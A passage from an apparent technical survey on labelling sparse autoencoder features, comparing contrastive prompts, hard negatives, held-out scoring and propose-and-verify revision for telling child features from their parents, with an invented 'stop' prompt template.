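A parent-only context is most informative when it differs from a child context only in the property that distinguishes the child feature from its parent. Two existing methods search for such matches automatically.

*Delphi*, EleutherAI's open-source library for labelling features, can find hard negatives with an embedding model, which gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. Delphi embeds the activating and non-activating contexts and retrieves the non-activating contexts closest to the activating ones. It then puts the activating contexts and the retrieved ones in a contrastive prompt.

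Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, choose a partner for each positive example separately. They worked with images, but the rule applies equally well to text. Let $x_k^+$ be one of the examples that strongly activate a feature, $X$ the whole dataset, $f(x)$ the feature's activation on example $x$, and $\mu$ its average activation over the dataset. Let $\phi(x)$ be the embedding of $x$, scaled to length 1. The partner is

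$$x_k^- = \underset{x \in X,\; f(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\; \langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

The contrasting example is the most similar one on which the feature's activation is below average. A sparse feature's average activation is close to zero, so nearly every example on which the feature does not fire qualifies.

This is too generous for a differential label. In a whole corpus, the closest match to "The neighbour's dog won't stop barking" might be "Our neighbour's dog barks all night". The word "stop" is the most obvious thing the second sentence lacks, so the comparison leads back to the parent's label. The remedy is to search only among the parent-only contexts:

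$$x_k^- = \underset{x \in P \setminus C}{\arg\max}\; \langle \phi(x_k^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

The match must now contain something that activates the parent. It might be "The neighbour's dog will stop barking once he is fed", which shares the dog, the barking and the word "stop" with the positive, and so draws attention to "won't". The equivalent change to Delphi's method is to build the search index from parent-only contexts alone. Either way, the labeller should use each negative only once, because the formula can return the same context for several positives.

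Matching does not always help. Meissen and colleagues tested two kinds of nearest-neighbour negatives on their three image datasets. Both did worse than random negatives on all three, and also worse than using no negatives.

| Negatives shown | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, better of two methods | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |

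The figures are F1 scores in percent, with GPT-4.1 writing the labels. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images which differ only in the desired concept are rare. If so, a nearest neighbour will also differ in several accidental ways, and the explainer may mistake any of these for the desired concept. Bouanani and colleagues warn that good matches may not exist in a small or specialised dataset, and that the search misses distinctions the embedding model doesn't capture. An embedding model that mainly captures topic will match texts about barking dogs with each other, but it may be of little use for a child feature defined by grammar.

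This evidence is a reason to be cautious about matching, but not to abandon it. Meissen and colleagues did not restrict the search to a parent's contexts, and their test appears to have used general negatives. A label that names only a fine difference is at a disadvantage on such a test, just as "comes after don't or won't" would be if it had to reject "don't worry". However, no one has shown that matching helps with parent and child features in text. A sensible first trial would use matched contexts for half of the negatives and random parent-only contexts for the rest. Even the random contexts are fairly hard negatives, since the parent fires on all of them.

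### Contexts that are hard to place

Weak activations do not belong clearly in any pool. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the most interpretable features were easy to recognise at every activation strength, but accuracy on the others fell sharply from the strongest activations to the weakest. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends a minimum activation because a weak activation usually means the activation vector has little in common with the pattern the encoder detects.

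The cut-off from the family check, a tenth of each feature's maximum, can also be used here. A context counts as the child's if the child's activation exceeds its cut-off, and as parent-only if the parent's activation exceeds its own cut-off and the child's is exactly zero. If the child fires below its cut-off, the labeller should leave the context out. Using it as a negative could mislead the explainer, because the child's pattern may be faintly present.

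With a TopK SAE, even an activation of zero can be misleading, because the encoder sets a child feature to zero when enough other features are stronger on that token. The labeller can check the child's value before the TopK step and discard examples where it only just missed the cutoff.

The first token of a text can distort the cut-off. Delisle and Tan explain that language models produce extremely large activations at a few positions, often the first. In Llama 3.1 8B they found 62 features that fire almost exclusively on the marker that opens a text. A single extreme activation could raise a feature's maximum so far that its ordinary activations all fall below a tenth of it. The labeller should therefore drop the opening position before calculating anything.

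A context on which both the child and a sibling fire belongs in the child pool, since the label has to cover it. These shared contexts should appear in the pool about as often as they do among the child's activations. If the child shares 30% of its activations with a sibling, a label written only from the other 70% may not describe the child as a whole. The sibling pool should contain only contexts where the sibling fires without the child.

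A single passage can also contain several tokens on which the parent fires. In "Don't stop until you reach the bus stop", the child fires on one "stop" and its sibling on the other. This passage is a child context, but it is confusing for an explainer. When there are enough contexts to choose from, those where the parent fires on only one token are clearer.

Near-duplicates are common in web text, where the same notice or advertisement may appear on thousands of pages. If ten of the child's contexts come from one advertisement, the explainer will probably describe the advertisement. Within a pool, the labeller should keep only one context from each set of near-duplicates. Matched pairs across pools should stay, because they are supposed to be alike.

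The same passage may appear in both the child pool and the parent-only pool. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the passages match up to the firing token and the child fires in only one of them, the cause must be earlier text that the excerpt leaves out, and a longer excerpt is needed to show it.

### Keeping contexts back for scoring

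A label must be tested on contexts the explainer did not see. Otherwise, a label that fits only incidental details of a few examples will get a good score. Delphi divides each feature's contexts into a training set for writing labels and a testing set for scoring them.

It is better to divide whole documents between label writing and testing than to divide individual contexts. Two excerpts from one article about a bus strike share a subject, a vocabulary and perhaps whole sentences, so one is not an independent test of a label written from the other. Delisle and Tan used separate articles for explanation and evaluation, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), the judge receives ten contexts from different held-out documents, without information about how strongly the feature fired.

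The labeller should first divide the documents into a prompt set and a test set, then remove any passage that appears in both, and only then search for matched negatives within each set. Searching first could put a child context in the prompt and its near-identical partner in the test. A labeller who plans to revise labels after seeing where they fail needs a third set of documents, because a test set that has guided revisions no longer gives an independent score.

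The format of the excerpts must not give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes stored test data for a GPT-2 feature in which every activating excerpt is 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is always the ninth token. In the non-activating excerpts, a random sampler placed the marks. A simple rule could therefore tell the two kinds of excerpt apart without using the label.

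Families make this easy to avoid because the parent fires in all three pools. The labeller can mark the token on which the parent fires and cut every excerpt the same way around it. In the child pool, this should be a token on which the child fires too. Overlapping features are an exception, because the labeller has to mark the child's token in contexts where only the child fires.

The table gives a possible allocation of examples for one child. The numbers are untested, but the totals for writing and final scoring match those of Paulo and colleagues. For scoring, they took ten activating contexts from each tenth of the feature's range, which also suits the child pool here.

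| Purpose | Child | Sibling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Revising it | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Final scoring | 100 | 50 | 50 |

This takes 160 child contexts from sufficiently separate documents, and many narrow features will not have that many in 10 million tokens. The best solution is to run the SAEs over more text. If that takes too much compute, the labeller can omit the revision set and accept the first label, or shrink the final test and report a wider margin of error. The labeller should also record which pool each context came from, to count a label's mistakes on siblings separately from those on the remainder.

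## Prompts that ask for the difference

Once the contexts are sorted into pools, the labeller has to decide what to show the explainer and what to ask it. Four methods could plausibly produce a differential label. No one appears to have compared them on parent and child features in text, so the arguments for each rely on related work.

| Approach | What the explainer receives | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
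| One contrastive prompt | Child contexts and parent-only contexts together | The label names an accidental difference |
| Subtraction | Each group of contexts in its own prompt | Subtraction removes too much or too little |
| Joint labelling | Contexts from all the siblings at once | The label separates the siblings but not the remainder |
| Restriction | The parent's label as well as contexts | A bad parent label misleads the explainer |

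### The same problem in document clustering

Researchers in information retrieval faced this problem long before SAEs, when they had to name groups of documents that an algorithm had sorted by similarity. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008), a standard textbook, distinguishes two approaches. Differential cluster labelling compares term frequencies in one cluster with those in the others. Cluster-internal labelling uses only the cluster itself, much as the usual SAE explainer is given only activating contexts.

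The textbook gives two examples of internal labels going wrong. The most frequent words in a cluster of news stories about oil may include "year" and "Tuesday". In a clustering of 10,000 Reuters stories, the title of the most central document in the oil cluster was misleading, since the cluster included stories about Hurricane Dolly because the storm affected oil prices.

In a hierarchy, a label has to distinguish a cluster from its parent and its children as well as from its siblings. A simple comparison between parent and child fails because the child's documents also belong to the parent. With SAE features, the labeller can avoid this overlap by comparing contexts where the child fires with contexts where the parent fires without the child.

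Another solution is to change how much each word counts. Moura, dos Santos and Rezende (2018), in *An experimental comparison of label selection methods for hierarchical document clusters*, describe a weighting scheme that Muhr and colleagues proposed in 2010. Its central part gives each term $t$ in a child cluster the score

$$w(t) = f_C(t) \cdot \log \frac{N_P}{n_P(t)}$$

Here $f_C(t)$ is how often the term occurs in the child, $N_P$ is the number of documents in the parent, and $n_P(t)$ is the number of those containing the term. The full scheme adds a similar factor for the whole collection, and one variant also gives more weight to terms that occur in only a few of the siblings.

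The table applies the central part to the "stop" family, with invented counts for 1,000 parent contexts, of which 200 belong to the child.

| Term | Parent contexts with the term | Child contexts with the term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| the | 600 | 120 | 61 |
| won't | 110 | 105 | 232 |
| barking | 5 | 4 | 21 |

"Stop" gets zero because every parent context contains it. This is the behaviour a differential label needs, and it takes no language model.

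Treeratpituk and Callan (2006) also scored candidate labels using information from the cluster, its parent and the whole corpus. They added a trainable threshold so that each cluster got only a few good labels. On hierarchies from the Open Directory Project, a web directory edited by volunteers, the resulting labels resembled the editors' own.

Counting words cannot distinguish "don't stop" from "I don't know when it will stop", and it misses any difference that the passages express in varied words. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) contrasts "characteristic" labels, which consist of terms from the documents and tend to be terse and full of jargon, with "descriptive" labels of the kind a human annotator would write. A language model can write descriptive labels, but the word scores are still a quick way to catch errors, such as an explainer's label about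 noisy animals when "won't" and "don't" top the list.

### Positives and negatives in one prompt

The most direct approach is to show the explainer both groups of contexts and ask what sets them apart. *Delphi*'s ContrastiveExplainer puts activating and non-activating contexts into a single prompt so that the explainer is less likely to name something that also occurs where the feature is inactive. The example in its documentation allows up to 15 activating contexts and 5 non-activating ones.

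Delphi draws its negatives from the whole corpus, so a labeller who uses this component should replace them with parent-only contexts. Five negatives are also few for a family, since they have to represent every important sibling and the remainder.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a more detailed contrastive prompt. They trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts, so each feature fires on a whole abstract instead of a token. GPT-4o received the five abstracts that most strongly activated a feature, plus randomly chosen abstracts that did not activate it. The prompt had four steps:

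1. List as many concepts as possible that the activating abstracts share, at several levels of detail.
2. Cross out every concept that also appears in the non-activating abstracts.
3. Choose the simplest remaining concept that fits the evidence.
4. Summarise it in one to eight words.

An instruction to use "Occam's razor" in the third step reportedly improved performance significantly. A second model then used the labels to predict which unseen abstracts would activate each feature. The median correlation between its confidence and the truth was 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning and 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics. These figures do not show how much the negative examples helped, because the study did not test a version of the prompt without them.

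With parent-only negatives, the explainer would correctly cross out "the word stop" in the second step. But if it followed the instruction literally, it would also cross out "don't" as soon as one negative contained "I don't know when the rain will stop". A child's distinguishing concept is often a relation between words that also occur in the negatives, so the prompt has to allow the explainer to keep the relation.

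### Labels with and without contrast images

The best evidence that negatives improve a label comes from vision models. Bouanani and colleagues paired each activating image with a similar image that activates the feature weakly, and tested whether these pairs help a model write labels.

The features came from a 30,000-feature SAE trained on the image representations of CLIP ViT-B/16, a model that gives images and captions comparable embeddings. The researchers picked the 200 features with the highest average activation. For each one, they gave an explainer a grid of the nine most strongly activating images and asked for three concepts, of at most four words each, that all nine shared. In the contrastive condition, they also gave it a grid of the nine partners and asked for concepts present in every image in the first grid and absent from the second. The explainers were InternVL3 and InternVL3.5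 vision-language models with 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters.

| Measure | Activating images only | With contrast images |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a label, in characters | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| Different labels among the 600 produced | 390 | 529 |

The number of different labels is more informative, because labels repeat when several children all get their parent's label. The number of labels that repeated one already in use fell from 210 of 600 without contrast images to 71 with them.

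More varied labels could still be wrong, so Bouanani and colleagues also measured how well the labels fitted. They used a separate image-text model, SigLIP, to estimate how strongly each label applied to held-out photographs, then correlated these estimates with the feature's real activations. The contrastive labels did significantly better for all but one of the explainers, with the largest gain, over 18%, for the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3. Contrastive labels were only 1.0% more similar to the activating images and 0.6% less similar to the contrast images.

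One feature fired on photographs of women in varied settings, while its contrast images mostly showed men. When shown both grids, the explainer consistently gave labels about women. These would have been good differential labels if the parent had been a "people" feature.

In a follow-up, the researchers added the generated labels to a vocabulary of ImageNet class names and used several automatic methods to choose the best label for each unit. They then used an image generator to make pictures of the chosen label and measured how strongly the unit responded, as a percentage of its maximum. The table gives the results for their own selection method, with 200 units per row. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are older image classifiers.

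| Units | Class names only | Plus labels from activating images | Plus contrastive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 neurons | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 neurons | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| TopK SAE features | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| ReLU SAE features | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Most of the gain came from having generated labels at all. Contrast added a further gain that was statistically significant over all units together but concentrated in two of the four rows. Contrast made little difference on two other measures.

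A trial on skin images is closer to the parent-child case because the activating and contrast images were almost alike, with an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1. GPT-5.2 labeled 64 SAE features from a dermatology model. Averaged over five selection settings, the correlation between label and activation was 0.165 with eight diagnostic names alone, 0.183 with labels from activating images and 0.217 with contrastive labels. For one feature, "hair shafts present" became "dense scalp hairs", a difference of degree that would be hard for an explainer to detect from activating images alone.

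These results are encouraging for a contrastive prompt, but Meissen and colleagues, also working with images, found that nearest-neighbour negatives produced worse labels than no negatives. The studies used different data, explainers and tests, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Neither study used text or drew its negatives from a parent feature.

### Subtracting one label from another

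The labeller could instead describe the child's contexts and the parent-only contexts in separate prompts, then remove whatever the two descriptions share. This method needs no new examples, so it is attractive where labels already exist, as they do for many public SAEs.

*CoSy* (2024) describes FALCON, a 2023 labelling method for image models. FALCON crops the images that most strongly activate a neuron and uses CLIP to find the five best-matching captions in LAION-400m, a collection of captioned web images. It extracts a list of concepts from these captions, does the same for images that activate the neuron least, and deletes from the first list any concept that is also on the second.

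Suppose the child's list in the "stop" family is "stop, verb, don't, won't" and the list for the parent-only contexts is "stop, verb, bus, command". Subtracting the second list from the first leaves "don't, won't", which is nearly right. Subtraction fails on fuller descriptions. If the child's label is "the word stop after don't or won't" and the parent's is "the word stop", exact matching removes nothing, while looser matching may treat the two as the same concept and remove everything.

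Bouanani and colleagues call the set difference brittle for a related reason. A concept can be partly relevant, but a list can only keep or delete it. Deleting "complaints" from the description of a feature for furious complaints leaves "furious" with nothing to describe. FALCON's coverage was also narrow, since only about 20% of neurons met its criteria for having an explanation. Its next step was therefore to explain groups of neurons that fire together.

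Bouanani and colleagues' selection method, Contrastive Semantic Projection, makes the subtraction gradual. It works on embeddings instead of lists of concepts. If $\phi(x^+)$ is the embedding of an activating image and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its partner, both of length 1, the method computes

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

The inner product measures how much the two images have in common, and $\gamma$ sets how much of that to remove, from nothing at 0 to all of it at 1. The method adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the label whose embedding best matches the sum.

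For a feature that fired on cobwebs, methods that used only activating images produced the labels "spider" or "garden spider", because nearly all of those images contained a spider. The contrast images had spiders and insects but no webs, and the projection recovered "spider web". Averaged over all units and vocabularies, the projection's labels scored 14% higher on the generated-image test than those of SemanticLens, the method it extends.

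Full subtraction can also remove too much. One feature fired on elephants, and its contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat. After removing everything the two groups shared, the method produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it produced "African elephant". The problem was more widespread on the skin images, where the groups were so alike that full subtraction left little, and the milder setting did better.

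A parent and child share a great deal by definition, so this danger is greater for them than for most pairs. Subtracting written labels also fails when the ordinary pipeline has given both features the same label, such as "the word stop". The result is then empty, and the labeller cannot tell whether the features are alike or the labels were too coarse. Subtraction is therefore a poor main method, but it is a quick way to find families whose labels need more work.

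### Labelling all the siblings together

In joint labelling, one prompt holds a numbered group of contexts for each child, and the explainer writes all the labels at once. This lets it use consistent wording across the family and detect duplicate labels. It also takes one call instead of several.

Published work on families has mostly gone in the other direction, from the members to a shared description. O'Neill and colleagues built what they call feature families in their SAEs of scientific abstracts. They kept only features whose labels already predicted activation well, and then proceeded as follows:

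1. They counted how often each pair of features fired on the same abstract, and divided by how often one of them fired. This is a form of coverage.
2. They dropped links below 0.1 and connected the features by their strongest remaining links, without loops.
3. They pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one, so that a family consists of a frequent feature and everything below it.
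4. They removed the parents and repeated the process, three times in all, to find smaller families inside the large ones, and discarded near-duplicates.

A typical family had five to seven members. GPT-4o then read the members' labels and wrote one description for the whole family, called a superfeature. In the astrophysics SAEs, a "Machine Learning" family included features for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. When GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict which abstracts would activate each family, typical F1 scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for astrophysics and 0.73 to 0.80 for machine learning.

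O'Neill and colleagues found that the low-scoring families seemed mostly spurious, which is unsurprising with a minimum coverage of only 0.1. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that passed their quality criteria.

Matching features between SAEs of different sizes also grouped "Luminous Blue Variables (LBVs)", "Lemaitre-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) Models" and "Lyman Break Galaxies (LBGs)", which are unrelated in meaning. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that only the similar acronyms may connect them.

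Two later projects also produced shared descriptions. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that play the board game Diplomacy and had a language model group features with similar labels. Three experts rated the group descriptions easier to apply than single-feature labels, by 0.83 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) had a model describe half of a group's features and then use that description to pick the other half from a mixed set. With their grouping method, the model picked correctly 60% to 74% of the time.

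All of this helps describe the genus. A shared description of the siblings can be used to check the parent's label, or to replace it where absorption has left the parent with gaps. It does not supply the difference, and grouping features by similar labels deliberately leaves out whatever distinguishes them.

A joint prompt for differences would need to include the remainder as its own group. Without it, the explainer might label the "stop" child "a verb in a statement", one sibling "part of a place name" and the other "a command". Those labels separate the siblings fairly well, but the first also fits "The rain will stop by noon". A long list of groups also makes the explainer more likely to give every feature a distinct label, even where the split is arbitrary.

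An H-SAE parent with 64 children, 20 contexts per child and 32 tokens per context needs a prompt of about 41,000 tokens, which current models can read. However, an explainer may not be able to keep 64 groups apart in one answer. For most families it seems better to write each label separately, then show the explainer the full set and ask only which labels overlap.

### Giving the explainer the parent's label

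The last approach is to tell the explainer what the parent responds to and ask only for the restriction that picks out the child. A simple way is to have it complete a sentence such as "The word stop, where it ...". The parent's label already gives the general category, so the explainer doesn't need to use its few words to repeat it.

No published work appears to have tested such prompts on SAE features. The most similar method uses the parent cluster to help label document clusters, and the evidence for it is mixed. Treeratpituk and Callan got good labels that way, but Moura and colleagues compared sixteen methods and concluded that the ones that "hardly consider hierarchical relations" had the best results. The case for asking for the difference is still strong, because the most common bad answer is the parent's label, and the prompt rules that answer out.

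An explainer given the parent's label may trust it even when it is wrong. Suppose a parent fires on buffers and cushions but also on "buff" and "Buffy", as the feature in the previous section did, and has the label "things that protect". Its child fires only on literal buffers. The correct difference is that the child's contexts are about protection. An explainer that must not repeat the parent's label cannot give that answer, and will look for another difference. The prompt should ask the explainer to report any contexts that the parent's label does not fit.

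An explainer needs parent-only contexts even if it has the parent's label. Given only the label "the word stop" and some child contexts, it could guess many restrictions but couldn't tell which of them also hold in the parent's other contexts.

### Labels from the model itself

A labeller can also get a description without using any examples. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports preliminary results from a method in which the language model explains its own features. Researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The meaning of the word X is", added a feature's direction to the model's activations at the position of X, and let the model finish the sentence.

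It worked for simple features in the early layers of an 18-layer model. A feature for "big" produced "big", and one for sport produced a rough definition of sport. More specific features often lost the part that made them specific:

| What the feature fires on | Completion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" | "he is the greatest of all time" | The name |
| "sheet" in text about spreadsheets | A thin, flat piece of material | Spreadsheets |
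| The opening bracket in ".bind(" in code | To tie or fasten | Programming |
| "of" in text about colours | No usable explanation | Everything |

The middle two features came from Claude 3 Sonnet and the others from the smaller model. Results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers scaled the direction, and the method succeeded less often on larger models. A second Michael Jordan feature, from a later layer, did produce "Jordan" at high strength.

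In the "sheet" and ".bind(" cases, the completion describes the word in general, which is roughly what a parent's label would be. This makes the method a bad choice for differential labels in its original form. One untested variation would be to insert only the part of the child's direction $d_c$ that the parent's direction $d_p$ does not contain. With both scaled to length 1, that part is

$$d_c - (d_c \cdot d_p)\, d_p$$

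This is the same operation as full subtraction in Contrastive Semantic Projection and could go wrong in the same way. It might still be worth trying as a source of extra candidates, since it does not depend on which contexts the labeller chose.

### A prompt for the "stop" family

The template below is an untested proposal that combines a contrastive prompt with the parent's label. Its contexts are all invented, and it uses fewer than the 20 child and 20 parent-only contexts suggested earlier. In this example, the child fires only when "don't" or "won't" comes immediately before "stop".

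```
All the passages below activate a broad feature of a language model.
Its label is "the word stop".
A narrower feature also fires on the passages in group A, but not on
those in groups B and C. The marked word is where the broad feature
fires. Words after the marked word cannot have affected either feature.
```

GROUP A: the narrower feature fires
1. The neighbour's dog won't <<stop>> barking.
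2. Don't <<stop>> now, we are nearly there.
3. My sister won't <<stop>> asking about the money.
4. I don't <<stop>> for lunch on Fridays.

GROUP B: a different narrow feature fires
5. <<Stop>> the car and let me out.
6. We met at the bus <<stop>> by the mill.

GROUP C: only the broad feature fires
7. The neighbour's dog will <<stop>> barking once he is fed.
8. She can't <<stop>> laughing at that photograph.
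9. I don't know when the rain will <<stop>>.

Complete this sentence: "The word stop, where it ..."

- List several possible differences first. Check each one against
  every passage, by number.
- Choose the simplest one that fits group A and does not fit B or C.
- Describe what group A has. Do not describe what B or C have.
- Do not repeat the broad feature's label.
- Use at most 15 words, and make the difference something a reader
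  could check from the passage alone.
- If no difference fits clearly better than chance, answer NONE.

End with three lines:
DIFFERENCE: the completion, or NONE
EXCEPTIONS: numbers of any passages it gets wrong
BROAD LABEL FAILS ON: numbers of any passages the broad label does not fit
```

Listing candidates and then eliminating them follows O'Neill and colleagues' prompt. The line for exceptions is there because real features are noisy. If the label had to fit all of group A and nothing else, the explainer would be more likely to answer NONE or to contrive a label that accommodates one stray passage.

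The prompt's sentence about later words is true of models such as GPT-2 and Llama, and it discourages answers such as "is followed by a verb ending in -ing". For an overlapping feature, the labeller should leave out the sentence that the explainer is asked to complete and, where only the child fires, mark the token it fires on.

A good output would be:

```
DIFFERENCE: comes directly after "don't" or "won't"
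EXCEPTIONS: none
BROAD LABEL FAILS ON: none
```

A bad output might look just as confident:

```
DIFFERENCE: expresses that something carries on
EXCEPTIONS: none
BROAD LABEL FAILS ON: none
```

The second answer sounds more insightful than the first and fits all of group A, but it also fits passage 8, where the laughing continues and the child does not fire. The explainer was therefore wrong to claim that it has no exceptions. "Appears in a sentence with don't or won't" would fail on passage 9. "Is neither a place nor an order" describes the siblings instead of the child. It fits all of group C and wrongly excludes passage 2, which is an order.

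The labeller can catch mistakes like these only if the prompt contains a passage that exposes them. Without passages 8 and 9, all but the last of these answers would look equally good. An explainer may also give different answers on different runs, so collecting several candidates is safer than accepting the first.

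## Proposing several differences and revising them

Any two groups of passages differ in several ways at once, and an explainer tends to name the most visible difference. *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare sets of model-written texts, quotes a participant who wondered whether stories with many different plots would be similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The study found no single measure that covers all the ways texts can vary.

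The same problem can arise in the "stop" family if most of the child contexts in a prompt happen to be complaints, such as "won't stop barking" and "won't stop asking about the money". "Describes something annoying" is then a real difference between the two groups, and it is easier to notice than a contraction before the verb. A labeller who collects one answer from one prompt can't tell whether it names the right difference. One way to find out is to test several candidates on more contexts and revise the best ones.

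### Propose and verify

This approach predates SAE labelling. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, treated the task as a search for the description $s$ with the highest classification accuracy:

$$\text{CA}(s) = \Pr(\text{people judge } x_1 \text{ to fit } s \text{ better than } x_0)$$

Here $x_1$ is a random passage from the first group and $x_0$ one from the second, so a useless description scores about 0.5. The system worked in four steps:

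1. A proposer, GPT-3, read five passages from each group and completed a sentence about how the groups differ.
2. It did this for 30 different samples, twice each, which gave 60 candidates. Some samples contained only passages that a separate classifier had found most typical of their group.
3. A verifier, a smaller question-answering model, estimated the accuracy of each candidate on 400 random pairs of passages.
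4. The system returned the five best candidates.

The researchers tried it on 54 text classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class. They counted a task as a success if any of the five descriptions came close to a human one.

| System | Successes |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no verifier | 7% |
| The same model with the verifier | 31% |
| The same model, trained for the task, with the verifier | 61% |
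| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, trained, with the verifier | 76% |

Today's models would propose much better candidates, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The rise from 7% to 31% is still informative because both rows used the same proposer and differed only in the checking. Small samples were originally needed because GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens. A current explainer can easily read 40 contexts, but varied samples are still useful because an accidental difference that dominates one sample may be missing from the next.

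Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to images in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). GPT-4 read captions for 20 images from each set and proposed ten differences, and the researchers repeated this three times with new samples. They then ranked all the candidates on the full sets. On the 50 hardest pairs of sets, such as salmon sushi and tuna sushi, the top candidate scored 61% and the best of the top five scored 80%, with half marks for partial matches.

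The top candidate's score depended heavily on the verifier. With the same captions and proposer, it was 31% when a language model checked the captions, 38% when a vision model answered yes or no about each image, and 61% when CLIP gave a graded similarity. Dunlap and colleagues attribute much of CLIP's advantage to its graded scores. A labeller could likewise have the scorer grade how well a label fits each context instead of answering yes or no.

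They also swapped roughly 30% of the images between the two sets to imitate noisy data. The top candidate still scored 49%, compared with 63% for pure sets. When both sets had the same mixture, a significance test removed nearly all the candidates. The first result is encouraging for real features, whose contexts are rarely clean, and the second for arbitrary splits, which should get no label.

A verifier gives the highest score to whichever difference best separates the groups, even if that difference is accidental. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built 300 artificial problems to study this. In a typical problem, the first group of texts was all in English and the second all in French, and the groups also differed, less consistently, in topic. The stated goal was to find the topic difference. GPT-4 found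 the intended difference in 5% of problems when it had neither the goal nor a verifier, 8% with only the goal, 15% with only the verifier and 27% with both.

Someone labelling a child feature can't state such a precise goal, because they are still trying to find out whether the difference is one of topic or grammar. They can only give the explainer the parent's label and mark the token on which the parent fires. If every child context in the sample also happens to be a complaint, "complaints" will pass verification. The main protection against this is more varied contexts, along with the newly written text that a later section covers.

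### Revision by counterexample

Verification can only select from existing candidates, so a revision step uses a candidate's mistakes to write a better one. The labeller has the scorer apply the label to fresh contexts, then gives the explainer the parent-only contexts that the scorer wrongly accepted and the child contexts that it missed. The table shows how this might work for the invented family.

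| Round | Label | Parent-only context it wrongly accepts | Child context it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | describes something annoying | The tenants upstairs will stop drumming at ten. | Don't stop reading until the last page. |
| 2 | comes after a negative word | My uncle can't stop humming in church. | None |
| 3 | comes directly after "don't" or "won't" | None | None |

The explainer needs both the wrongly accepted contexts, which push it towards a narrower label, and the missed ones, which push it towards a broader label. Given only the wrongly accepted contexts, it might produce "comes directly after won't", which excludes every parent-only context but loses half of the child's. It should also get some contexts that the old label classified correctly, so that it doesn't fix one mistake by making another.

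Some apparent counterexamples are the scorer's mistakes. If the label is "comes directly after don't or won't" and the scorer marks "can't stop humming" as a match, the label needs no change. So before revising a label, the explainer should check whether the label, read literally, fits the context.

Bills and colleagues used a form of this in 2023. They had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to an explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and revised the explanation, which raised its score. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, because these are better at proving an explanation wrong. Contexts that activate the parent but not the child should serve the same purpose.

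### What labelling agents gain

In more recent systems, a language model agent runs the whole loop, deciding which tests to run on a feature and when to revise its explanation. *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several explanations of each feature over many turns. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features may seem impossible to interpret only because earlier studies allowed a single attempt at explaining them. None of these systems compares a child feature with its parent, and the evidence on whether they improve on a single pass is mixed.

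*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gain from revision. Its agent, DAFI, labels features of Gemma 2 2B and revises the labels for up to ten rounds. To test a label, a language model writes prompts that fit it and "boundary" prompts that nearly fit it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and the share of boundary prompts that do not. Over 100 features, the first labels scored 82.1% and the revised ones 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Revision helped more when the agent started from poorer evidence, raising the score from 72.7% to 88.5%.

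This test is closer to a differential one than most, because the boundary prompts are near misses. But the prompts come from the label, so a label that is too narrow can score well. "Comes directly after won't" would get a perfect score if the boundary prompts happened to be commands and bus stops, even though it misses every "don't stop". One of the agent's standard repairs makes such labels more likely, because it narrows the label to the tokens already seen when too few of the fitting prompts activate the feature. Natural contexts from the child pool would reveal the cases that the label misses.

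Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing hypotheses about features of Gemma 2 2B and found no overall gain over single-pass labels from Delphi. On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% and Delphi's 83.8% over three kinds of score. The agent did correct some clear errors. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the preposition "on", and the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

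The reported failures are more useful than the averages. In several runs, the agent found a correct label but kept refining it and ended with a worse one. In another, it tried 45 rephrasings in a row without running any new tests, for a gain of 2%. It also lost track of early findings in long runs, and did better once it could save notes and reread them before writing the final label. A revision loop should therefore keep every earlier label as a candidate and require new evidence for each change.

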